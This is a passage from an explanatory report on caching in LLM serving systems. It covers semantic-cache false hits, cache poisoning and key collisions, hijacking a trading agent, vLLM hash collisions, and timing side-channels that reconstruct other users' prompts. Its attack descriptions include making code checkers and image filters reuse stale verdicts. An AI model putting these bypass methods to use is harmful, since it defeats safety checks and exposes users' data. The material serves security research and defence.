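| Can I return an ink cartridge if I have opened it? | (4, 4, 7) | 0.96 | No |
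| Do you give refunds on sealed cartridges? | (1, 4, 8) | 0.93 | Yes |

All three vectors have a length of 9, so the first similarity is (12 + 24 + 42) / 81, or 0.96. The question that shares the stored question's wording scores higher than the one that shares its meaning.

With a threshold of 0.90, both customers get the stored "Yes," which is wrong for the first. A threshold of 0.95 is worse, because the cache still gives the first customer the wrong answer and no longer saves any money on the second. At 0.97, the cache returns no wrong answers, but the company pays for the model to answer both questions.

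In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that if a wrong match scores at least as high as the right one, no similarity threshold can accept the right one and reject the wrong one. They argue that wrong matches often score this high because an embedding compresses a question and can lose the detail that changes its answer.

### How often the match is wrong

Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three public collections of prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the collection's labels put the two prompts in the same group. The share of valid hits was 15.8 percent for chat prompts, 14.2 percent for web searches and 53.3 percent for classification tasks.

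Higher thresholds give much better results. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested three of them on prompts from the same collections and on two streams whose content changed over time:

| Threshold | Chat prompts answered from the cache | Searches answered from the cache | Highest share of all requests answered wrongly in any run |
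|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% |

The figures in the last column apparently come from the chat prompts. If so, about 8 percent of the hits were wrong at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the errors, but mainly because it halved the hits.

Both studies used an e5 embedding model for the chat prompts. With this model, a cache seems to be usually wrong at a threshold of 0.90 and usually right at 0.97. GPTCache's default of 0.8 would presumably do even worse with e5, though GPTCache uses other embedding models by default. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) also notes that a threshold that works with one embedding model may be far too low for another.

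Earlier tests of GPTCache found many false hits too. *MeanCache* (2024) sent 700 questions that had no equivalent in the cache. GPTCache answered 233 of them from the cache, and the paper's own system, also called MeanCache, answered 89. *InstCache* (2024) used another language model to check GPTCache's hits at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, and concluded that neither threshold guaranteed that the matched questions meant the same thing.

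There is also a limit on how many hits a cache can have without making mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, prove a simple bound, which for a whole cache amounts to

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − v/h

where h is the share of requests answered from the cache and v is the share for which the cache holds a valid answer. If the cache holds valid answers for 30 percent of requests but responds to 40 percent, at least a quarter of its hits must be wrong. In Cui and colleagues' search data, 30 percent of the queries had no equivalent at all, so a cache that answered more than 70 percent of them would be bound to make errors.

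### Setting a budget for errors

Some newer caches let the operator choose an error rate instead of a similarity threshold. The operator sets a budget δ, and the cache tries to ensure that

wrong answers from the cache / all requests ≤ δ

vCache, which introduced this approach, learns a separate rule for each stored question. Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, shares what it learns among questions with the same meaning. It also sends a fifth of the requests that it could answer to the main model instead, to check whether the stored answers would have been right.

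With an error budget of 1 percent, Surplus answered 25.5 percent of the chat prompts and 6.9 percent of the searches from its cache, while vCache answered 16.4 and 3.5 percent. Surplus stayed within budget in all 15 combinations of data and budget, and vCache in 14. These results are good, but they show that a careful cache may save little. On searches, a cache with a fixed threshold of 0.98 had more than twice as many hits as Surplus, but it made more errors than the budget allowed.

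A budget of 1 percent also sounds stricter than it is, because it counts every request, including those the model answers. On the searches, Surplus answered only 6.9 percent of requests from the cache and gave a wrong answer to about 0.66 percent of all requests, so nearly one in ten of the cached answers it returned was wrong. On the chat prompts, about one in 50 was wrong.

Testing a cache once, before deployment, may not be enough. In one comparison, Cui and colleagues set a threshold that kept wrong answers within a 1 percent limit on the first tenth of a stream of requests. The requests were sorted by subject, so later ones differed from the early ones, and the cache answered 11 to 13 percent of all requests wrongly.

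The budget also depends on what counts as a right answer. vCache treats a stored answer as correct if it agrees with the answer the model would generate now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this kind with a model that was right only 8 to 38 percent of the time. Between 62 and 92 percent of the cache's hits were wrong, mostly because the cache repeated the model's own mistakes. Cui and colleagues measured errors on searches against labels that were more lenient than human reviewers, so their true error rates may be somewhat higher.

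### What this means for safety tests

Evaluating a model on its own doesn't test the cache. This creates several problems, which are inferred from how semantic caches work, not from reported incidents.

**A cached answer may come from an older version of the model.** Suppose a developer finds that its model recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and releases a corrected version on Monday. The new version passes every test, but a customer who asks on Tuesday may still get a cached answer that the old version wrote on Sunday. How long old answers remain depends on the cache. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, while GPTCache keeps up to 1,000 entries and removes old ones to make room.

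There is some laboratory evidence that caches serve outdated answers, but it doesn't cover what happens after a safety fix. When *Many Steps into One* loosened the matching rule of its vCache-style system so that the cache answered about 85 percent of requests, outdated answers rose to between 100 and 536 per 10,000.

**The model may have written the cached answer for a different kind of user.** A nurse and a 15-year-old could ask almost the same question about an overdose. A model told that the user is a nurse may give details that it would withhold from the teenager. A cache that compares only the questions could then send the nurse's answer to the teenager. Tests of the product's protections for under-18s would miss this unless they included the cache.

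**Another model may have written the cached answer.** If a router mistakenly sends a question to a weak model and the cache stores the poor answer, everyone who later asks something similar may get it too, even when the router would have sent their questions to the stronger model.

A cache might also store a refusal to a harmful question and return it to someone who asked a harmless one. The reverse error is more worrying. A request the model would have refused could match a harmless question it had answered, and the cache would return that answer. The answer might be of little use to an attacker, but a test would wrongly record that the model had complied.

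A cache can also spoil repeated tests. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a certain prompt one time in 100. A tester who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. If a cache returns the first answer all 100 times, that chance falls to 1 percent. And if the first answer is unsafe, the tester will record a failure rate of 100 percent. Testers who reword a prompt slightly to check whether the model behaves consistently could also get the same cached answer each time.

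### Attacks that plant an answer

False hits become a security problem when strangers share a cache. In a poisoning attack, an attacker gets a false or harmful answer into the cache, and other people receive it when they ask a similar question. The attacker can do this with an ordinary account, without breaking into the server or changing the model.

Wu, Wang and colleagues presented the first detailed study of such attacks at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They tested GPTCache and the semantic caches of Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba with default settings. For each setup, they made 500 attempts, each with a randomly chosen target question and 1,000 other questions already in the cache. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer to the target question conveyed what the attacker wanted, and they used a language model to judge this.

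Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied a related attack, which they call a key collision, in a paper from January 2026. They made a malicious request match an ordinary question with a quite different meaning, and tested this on 50 questions from a public collection. Their figures show how often the ordinary question retrieved the planted entry:

| System | Poisoning: attacker's answer returned | Key collision: planted entry retrieved |
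|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 88% | 87% |
| Amazon | 82% | 81% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89% | 88% |
| Alibaba | 87% | not tested |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because a planted entry may be harmless if the model refused to write what the attacker wanted. On GPTCache, the victim's answer showed the attacker's influence in 81 percent of cases, below the 87 percent retrieval rate.

The poisoned answer could reach people who worded the target question differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 20 variations on each of 20 target questions, and 70 to 96 percent of the variations retrieved the poisoned answer from GPTCache, depending on the version of the attack. The attack also worked in 81 percent of attempts on GPTCache's image feature. In one example, it added a company's logo to a picture that someone else had requested.

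The attack succeeded less often when the cache already held genuine questions very similar to the target, because one of those could match instead. The researchers filled the cache with random questions, so the attack may succeed less often than they measured on popular subjects, where many people have already asked nearly the same thing.

Keeping the cache's embedding model secret helps only partly. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues prepared their attack on one embedding model and used it against a cache with a different one, the cache retrieved the planted entry between 50 and 87 percent of the time. When the models were the same, it did so at least 92 percent of the time.

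### Cached answers that make agents act

A wrong cached answer in a chat can mislead the user. Some agents also cache their decisions about which tool to use, so a false hit can make an agent carry out a step that it chose for another user.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with tasks based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools. Without an attack, the agent chose the right tool 93.2 percent of the time and reached the right final answer 87.0 percent of the time. Under attack, these rates fell to 8.7 and 3.2 percent. The paper defines the rates inconsistently, but this reading fits its finding that 90.6 percent of the attacks produced a false hit.

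The researchers also built a financial agent that could place stock orders. In a normal run, a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, and the agent gave a cautious answer and made no trades. In the attacked run, the user's question about market news matched an entry the attacker had planted, and the agent sold 5,000 shares from the user's account.

This was a single demonstration with a simulated victim. A real trading service might ask the user to confirm a sale, and it would be unwise to cache trades. Still, the example shows why an agent's permissions matter more than the similarity threshold, since an agent that can only read the news can't sell anything even if its cache returns the wrong answer.

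### When a prefix cache changes an answer

A prefix cache leaves the model's answer unchanged only if the server correctly recognizes that two prompts share the same text.

The serving software vLLM labels each stored block of computation with a hash, a number calculated from the text. Comparing hashes is faster than comparing the text. Occasionally two different texts have the same hash, which is called a collision. The server may then reuse the computation from the wrong text, and the model will respond as if it had read something that wasn't in the prompt.

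On February 6, 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) disclosed that a change in the programming language Python had made hash collisions predictable in vLLM. Someone who knew which prompts a service used could deliberately fill the cache with computation from a colliding prompt. Version 0.7.2 fixed this by starting vLLM's hash calculation from a different value each time the program runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record of the flaw, advises all users to upgrade and lists no workaround.

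The advisory estimates that a cache of 50,000 messages would have one accidental collision per trillion requests, or about one every 2,700 years for a service with a million requests a day. It rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, partly because an attack is complicated.

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, another paper from NDSS 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues later found a collision in about half an hour on two ordinary processor cores, for roughly five cents. They used a version of vLLM from before the fix. The attacker still had to know the prompts in use, but this isn't always hard, because some companies publish their standing instructions. The researchers based one test on instructions published for the chatbot Grok.

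### Six attacks in *Cache Me, Catch You*

The vLLM flaw was part of a wider pattern. *Cache Me, Catch You* examined ten popular programs for serving models or building applications with them, and describes six types of attack on three kinds of cache:

| Cache | What the attack did | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Changed the standing instructions behind other users' answers | Succeeded on vLLM |
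| Prefix | Made a code checker reuse its verdict on harmless code | The checker missed a malicious package |
| Prefix | Hid part of a program from the code checker | The checker missed a malicious package |
| Image | Made an image filter reuse its verdict on another picture | The filter let through a banned picture |
| Semantic | Planted answers that promoted a competitor | 66% of customers' requests hit a planted entry on average, 72% at most |
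| Semantic, in an application that also looks up documents | Planted similar answers | More requests matched, but 8% of the matches gave an unpoisoned answer |

Three of the six attacks targeted automated checks instead of other users. These attacks matter for safety because many serving stacks use a language model as a filter, and the filter may have its own cache. The image test used a hypothetical cat lovers' forum where a model blocked pictures of dogs. The model correctly recognized a dog when the cache was empty, but approved the same picture after the attack because the server reused the cached result for an altered image. A test of the filter's accuracy would not have revealed this weakness.

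The evidence for the semantic attacks is narrower. The researchers used 100 customer requests, all from people who wanted to cancel a subscription, and assumed that the attacker could send unlimited requests. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 75 percent, but its results section gives a lower one. Most of the other attacks only demonstrated that a particular weakness existed, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a typical service.

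### Defenses and their costs

Flaws in prefix and image caches are fairly easy to fix. A server can mix a secret random value into each hash, or use a stronger hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find collisions. According to *Cache Me, Catch You*, SHA-256 adds 100 to 200 billionths of a second per token, or at most 0.4 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt. For images, the server can include the dimensions and color information in the hash.

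Semantic caches are harder to protect because they have to match different texts to be useful. A higher similarity threshold stops some attacks, but Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the attacks' success rate stayed about the same until the threshold passed 0.95. A cache with a threshold that high will also reject many legitimate matches.

Filters that inspect each incoming request did poorly in the same study. The three kinds tested had average F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.53, where a high score means that a filter catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. Many malicious requests looked harmless on their own, and the problem was visible only when the stored answer was paired with someone else's question. The researchers therefore proposed checking how naturally the answer follows from the new question, which raised the F1 score to 0.87. They expect this to work less well for matters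 of opinion, such as which headset is best, because a planted recommendation can follow naturally from the question.

A language model can also check every hit. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, this reduced the share of requests that received a planted entry from 66 to 27 percent, but it typically adds between 0.2 and 3 seconds to the response time. An operator who installed the cache for speed may not accept that delay. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* proposes running the check in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. But if the checking model approves a bad match, the error affects people who ask later.

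Zhang, Yao and colleagues developed a faster defense in September 2026. It looks for signs that a stored question contains something irrelevant to the new one and that this extra content shaped the stored answer. Most of the work happens when the cache saves an entry, so each hit takes only about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds longer. They compared it with other defenses on about 2,400 poisoned entries, setting each one to reject roughly 5 percent of valid hits:

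| Defense | Poisoned entries blocked, by type of attack | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24–96% | none |
| Language model as judge | 70–100% | 4.4 seconds |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues' method | 82–98% | 0.02 milliseconds |

The new method reduced the success rate of the attack in Wu, Wang and colleagues' study from 80.2 to 2.6 percent. In tests of attacks designed to get around the method, the most successful worked in 8.7 percent of attempts, and that attacker knew the victim's exact question. The method covers only single requests, so its results may not apply to caches that store long conversations.

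The simplest protection is to give each user a separate cache, so that an attacker can poison only their own answers. This also prevents strangers from using response times to learn what others have asked. But one person rarely asks the same question twice, so the operator would lose most of the savings. A company could instead share a cache only for a fixed list of public questions, such as its opening hours, and write or approve those answers itself. This would save less than an open cache, but attackers couldn't plant answers in it.

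### How vendors responded

The developers of vLLM, GPTCache and the serving program AIBrix adopted fixes proposed in *Cache Me, Catch You*. vLLM's developers added SHA-256 as an option and changed how the program identifies images. GPTCache's developers accepted a patch that lets operators check hits with a language model. The developers of SGLang, rtp-llm and LMDeploy acknowledged the problems, but the paper doesn't report any fixes from them. Operators have to install or turn on some of these protections, so some services that use the fixed software may still be vulnerable.

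The cloud companies' responses were more limited. Alibaba confirmed the risk that Wu, Wang and colleagues had reported and said it would add a warning to its documentation. Amazon and Microsoft confirmed receiving the report and were still investigating when the paper appeared. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wrote that they were coordinating with the relevant developers but reported no responses.

None of the three attack studies documents an attack on real users, and neither do the two public records of the vLLM flaw. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran their cloud tests in their own applications, so no outside customer received a poisoned answer. An attacker would need to find an application that shares its semantic cache among users, and Alibaba's default 10-second expiry time would limit how long each planted answer lasted.

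The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a person who receives a poisoned answer will probably assume the model made a mistake. To detect the poisoning, the operator would need a log that shows which answers came from the cache and which earlier request produced each one.

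## Prompt caches shared between users

A prefix cache shared between strangers can cause harm even if every answer is correct, because a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

### Why the response starts sooner

Before a model writes the first word of an answer, it has to process the whole prompt. A prefix cache lets the server skip the part it has already processed. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that reusing 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on one graphics chip. A program can measure that difference, though a person wouldn't notice it.

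*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the server normally looks for matching text regardless of who sent it. Suppose a law firm asks a model about a confidential merger agreement. Someone else with a copy of the agreement could submit it and learn from a fast response that another customer had recently done the same. They wouldn't see the firm's question or the model's answer, and the response time alone wouldn't identify the firm, although they might guess.

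Unlike a poisoned or colliding cache entry, this kind of leak doesn't change anyone's answer.

The risk depends on who shares the cache. If each user has a separate cache, nobody can learn about anyone else's prompts from it. If an organization shares one, an employee might learn what the chief executive has been asking about. If all customers share one, anyone with an account could learn about anyone else's prompts.

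### An audit of 17 providers

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new random prompts with those for prompts whose openings they had already sent from a second test account. If the accounts didn't share a cache, the two sets of response times should have had the same distribution.

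The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maximum over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

F₁(t) is the share of possibly cached prompts that got a response within t seconds, F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts, and D is the largest gap between the two. If 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second got a response within 0.4 seconds, D would be at least 0.4. The researchers measured 250 response times for each group and required a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. A D of just under 0.3 would have met that requirement.

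| Widest sharing detected | Providers |
|---|---|
| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, and the embedding models of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure |
| One organization | Anthropic, and OpenAI's chat model |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together, and Azure's chat model |

Seven of the 17 providers therefore shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI's chat model matched the companies' documentation, which suggests that the test worked. But the test could miss a cache. It found no significant difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek's responses included a count of cached tokens, which proved that it had a cache. Percy Liang, Together's co-founder, also worked on this audit.

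In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified the providers whose caches they had detected, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out, so the table describes these services as they were in 2024.

### What the timing revealed about one model's design

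The audit also found that OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, responded faster to a prompt whose opening matched an earlier prompt's, even when the ending was new. OpenAI hadn't published this detail.

A server can reuse the numbers it computed for a text's opening if the model is a decoder, as nearly all chat models are. In an encoder, the numbers for each token depend on the whole text, so a new ending changes the numbers for the opening and the server can't reuse them. Embedding models can have either design. Gu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder, assuming that it was a transformer, the standard type of language model. They also confirmed that the embedding changed with the ending, so the service wasn't returning a stored result.

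Giving each user a separate cache would not have hidden this, because a single user could have made the same comparison. A provider that wants to keep such details secret would have to turn caching off or hide its effect on speed.

### From recognizing a prompt to reconstructing it

Reading an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming that someone sent a known document. Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token, and a single wrong guess makes every later guess useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the guess itself enters the cache.

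Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, did reconstruct prompts on their own server. They presented the work at NDSS, the security conference where other researchers later presented the cache-poisoning studies. They ran Llama 2 13B, an open model, on one chip with the serving software SGLang:

| What the attacker already knew | Prompts at least partly recovered | Average share of the text recovered |
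|---|---|---|
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input, but not the template | 98% | 91% |
| Neither | 95% | 81% |

In one example, the researchers knew the template of a fitness prompt and recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. The results were weaker for less predictable text. Without prior knowledge, they fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, recovered part of another 102 and failed on 22.

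The attack worked only if the cache kept the victim's text for long enough, the attacker could tell when the server reused it, and the server accepted many requests from the attacker. Recovering a whole prompt without prior knowledge took about 1,500 to 4,800 requests on average, depending on the type of prompt. SGLang made reuse unusually easy to detect because it served requests with longer cache matches first, so the researchers could observe the order of the responses instead of measuring small delays.

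A commercial service would probably be a harder target. The attack recovered less text once the test server had more than about 200 simulated users, because their requests filled the memory. Together, those users sent less than one request per second. Rare words were also hard to recover. In one case, 1,200 requests failed to find the first token of a Turkish sentence. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, where an attacker's request might go to a different machine from the victim's.

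### Gateways that combine their customers

More recent tests have found that providers' separation of accounts' caches can fail when customers use a gateway. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found no sharing between accounts when requests went directly to the providers, but found sharing for all three when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter.

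OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests through its own account with each provider, so the provider treats them as coming from one customer and lets them share a cache. In tests between two OpenRouter accounts, Groq reported cached text every time and OpenAI did so in 4.8 percent of tests. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider accounts. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it, but his paper doesn't mention a fix.

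The evidence for Groq and OpenAI came from their counts of cached tokens, not from timing, so hiding the difference in speed would not be enough to stop the leak. Providers report these counts partly to help customers understand their bills.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter in summer 2026 and found that accounts shared a prompt cache for 12 of them, which handled 33.7 percent of the tokens sent to the 28. For one model, they found no sharing on the route they tested. They got inconclusive results for 11 and didn't test the other four. They also tried five open-source gateway programs, none of which gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared a provider account, all five programs leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the researchers saw no sharing between customers with Google Gemini's automatic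 cache.

On one commercial route, the researchers also recovered an eight-word secret that they had planted. Each word was one of four known possibilities, and recovering the secret took 258 requests. They calculate that the same method would need 98,370 requests if each word could be any of 2,048. Rate limits and short cache lifetimes would make an attack of that size difficult, though neither is designed as a security measure.

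### When the delay is measurable

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in speed was clearest with long shared openings, large models, slower chips and quiet servers. On a busy server, queueing delays hid the difference. Gu and colleagues also found a weaker signal for short openings but saw no clear effect of model size on Fireworks, possibly because Fireworks runs larger models on more chips.

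Heavy traffic may protect users less than this suggests. When the server skips work for one request, the requests queued behind it also finish sooner, so an attacker can also learn from them. Sun and Xiao scored each kind of measurement from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect) by how much more often it indicated "cached" when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't. For a 1,024-token text on a server at a quarter or half of its capacity, the response time of the matching request scored at most 0.19, while measurements of the other requests scored at least 0.98.

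These were laboratory tests, and an attacker would face other obstacles. When four servers took requests in turn, a single attempt scored at most 0.11 because it usually reached the wrong server. False alarms also matter when an attacker tests many guesses. Sun and Xiao estimate that if only one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive result could be right as little as 14 percent of the time.

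### The cost of separate caches

The simplest defense is to give each customer a separate cache. The server can do this by including a customer-specific value when it labels stored text, so identical prompts from two customers no longer match. vLLM supports this.

Researchers disagree about how much efficiency is lost when users stop sharing a cache. Gu and colleagues expected a modest loss, because different users rarely send the same long opening, but *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gains. The loss probably depends on what users send. People who use the same coding agent all send its standing instructions, and Sun, Cai and colleagues found identical openings of 1,559 to 8,794 tokens in three such programs.

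Current prices allow a rough calculation. For a million tokens of input to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a normal price of $4, a price of $5 to store them in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 to read them from it. Suppose 100 customers of a gateway use an agent with a 10,000-token opening, and the cache never expires between requests. The opening would cost:

| Requests per customer | One shared cache | Separate caches |
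|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| 20 | $4.05 | $8.80 |
| 200 | $40.05 | $44.80 |

Separating customers' caches is expensive when many customers each send a few requests, but adds little cost when each sends many. In a simulation based on real conversations, Sun, Cai and colleagues estimated that full separation would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the agent's public instructions, and separating everything after them, raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent. With this approach, the operator has to be sure that the shared part contains nothing private.

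Other systems try to share only text that seems safe. Pennas and colleagues' system restricts prompt openings that different users reuse in suspicious ways. It achieved up to 70 percent more cache reuse and up to 30 percent lower latency than separate caches. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports handling up to 2.66 times as much work as systems that separate users. But Sun and Xiao found that selective sharing doesn't guarantee privacy. In their tests, the markers that Pennas and colleagues' system uses to track ownership revealed whether a text was in the cache.

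A provider can also keep the shared cache but delay the response so it looks uncached. This still saves computation, and according to *Mirage* (2026), customers wait no longer than they would with separate caches. But delaying only the matching request doesn't hide its effect on the requests behind it. Random delays would need to be at least about ten times as long as the time saved to hide most of the signal. Sun and Xiao prove more generally that if customers can notice any benefit from text that strangers have cached, the benefit reveals something about that text. They recommend separate caches for groups that need protection from each other.

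### What providers promise

The major providers' documentation now rules out sharing between unrelated customers:

| Service | Stated limit on sharing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | One workspace within an organization |
| OpenAI's API | One organization |
| Azure's OpenAI models | One Azure subscription |
| Claude on Google Cloud | One project, according to Google |

Anthropic describes the last limit differently from Google Cloud, writing that caches on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock are separated only by organization. A company that uses Google Cloud projects to keep two teams apart should find out which description is right.

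These limits don't separate the users of a single customer's app. OpenAI suggests that developers assign each of their customers a separate cache key, which it says can "help prevent cache-hit probing," but developers have to set this up. Anthropic's workspaces offer firmer separation, but an organization can have only 100, according to Sun, Cai and colleagues, so a large gateway can't give one to every customer. Microsoft says Azure customers can't turn caching off.

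### Why testing the answers misses the leak

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft say that prompt caching doesn't affect the model's output. If that is true, a service that shares a cache between unrelated users will score the same on tests of accuracy, refusals and harmful content as one that doesn't.

Using a cache may slightly change the output in some cases. Gu and colleagues noticed that each number in OpenAI's embeddings changed by about 0.0001 or less when the response came quickly, perhaps because the cache stored its data at lower precision. Such a change would hardly affect a benchmark score. A tester who noticed it would learn only that the server had used a cache, not whose text was in it.

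To check for sharing, a tester has to compare response times or cached-token counts using at least two accounts. The test requests also have to take the same route as customers' requests. In Fahey's tests, the same models passed when he called the providers directly and failed when he went through OpenRouter.

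## ChatGPT's 2023 data leak and later incidents

A shared prompt cache can reveal that a stranger sent a certain text, but it doesn't show the text itself. On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have shown a few of them strangers' payment details. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the leak to a bug in redis-py, a free software library. The bug affected the part of the web service that looked up account information, not the language model.

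### How one user's data reached another

Redis is a program that keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. OpenAI used it to store user information, so its servers did not have to check the main database for every request. Unlike a semantic or prefix cache, this cache was not used to produce the model's answers.

The redis-py library kept a pool of open connections between OpenAI's server and Redis. For each request, the server took a connection from the pool, sent the request, read the reply and returned the connection. The next request on that connection could be for a different user.

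Replies on a connection carried no label saying which request they answered. The library relied on their order and treated the first waiting reply as the answer to the latest request. This worked as long as the server collected every reply, but a cancelled request could leave one behind. Suppose Ana opens ChatGPT and closes the page a moment later:

1. The server asks Redis for Ana's list of conversations.
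2. The server cancels the request before it collects the reply, and returns the connection to the pool.
3. Redis has already received the request, so it sends Ana's list anyway. The list waits on the connection.
4. Ben opens ChatGPT, and the server uses the same connection to ask for his list.
5. The server collects the first reply it finds, which is Ana's list, and shows it to Ben.

Whoever uses the connection next will receive Ben's list. TuxCare's copy of the public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), calls this pattern "off-by-one."

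The mix-up usually caused an error instead of a leak. Ben could see Ana's data only if it had the type that the server expected for his request. If his request had called for a number, for example, the server would have failed to process Ana's list, and Ben would have had to try again.

The bug was in the library before March 20, but it rarely mattered until OpenAI changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day. The change, which OpenAI doesn't describe further, accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data.

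### What other users could see

| Information | Where another user could see it | Scale given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | The list of past chats | None |
| Possibly the first message of a new conversation | The list of past chats | None |
| Card type and last four digits | Subscription emails sent to the wrong person | Included in the 1.2 percent below |
| Name, email address, payment address, card type, last four digits and expiry date | The page for managing a subscription | 1.2 percent of active Plus subscribers, counting the emails |

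The 1.2 percent is the share of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time whose payment information may have been visible. OpenAI believed strangers saw the data of far fewer people, because somebody had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page during those hours. No full card numbers leaked. OpenAI also thought some earlier emails or pages might have contained the wrong person's details, but it confirmed no such cases.

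The 1.2 percent figure doesn't measure how many users had their conversation titles exposed, though people often quote it as the size of the whole leak.

The nine hours covered the full working day in Rome, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. OpenAI received its first user report at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, almost seven hours after the server change, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali.

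### The repair and an earlier warning

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on March 20 and later restored everything except a few hours of chat history. It sent a patch to the developers of redis-py and notified the people whose payment information might have leaked. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which can stop a similar leak even if the library has another bug.

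The library's first repair was incomplete because it changed only pipeline operations, in which a program sends several commands together. Launchpad's *CVE 2023-28859*, the record of a second repair, explains that other commands could still send one request's data to another. A company that installed version 4.5.3 would have remained vulnerable until it moved to 4.5.4.

TuxCare's record lists the first flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. A general rating like this can't reflect what each company keeps in its cache, which in OpenAI's case included billing addresses.

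Six weeks before the leak, a programmer reported a related fault to the library's developers. merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, described how cancelling certain commands made the next command on the connection hang. The report was about delays, so readers could easily have missed that the same weakness might expose private data. OpenAI later told the Italian authority that the bug had been unknown before the incident.

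### The Italian decision and its annulment

The leak prompted the Italian authority to investigate ChatGPT more broadly. On March 30, 2023, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and on April 11 it suspended the ban, subject to several conditions.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach to the competent regulator. OpenAI reported the leak to Ireland's regulator on March 23 and expected it to inform the others. The report listed 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, found that this wasn't enough. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time and founded its Irish subsidiary on March 24, so in the Garante's view it had to notify the regulator of every country with affected users.

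In November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for this and several other violations, including the lack of an age check. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The court held that the authority should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's subsidiary there. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the authority that in practice "amounts to a defeat on the merits." But the court never considered whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy.

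In its decision, the Italian authority also describes the technical cause differently from OpenAI. It attributes the leak to the system that distributed traffic among servers, and says that coding errors duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and attached them to other users' queues. If this is accurate, strangers could have seen whole exchanges, not just titles and first messages. The authority may instead have been loosely describing the redis-py bug, which also involved replies in the wrong queue. It is hard to tell because the published decision omits part of the technical explanation.

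### Character.AI in December 2024

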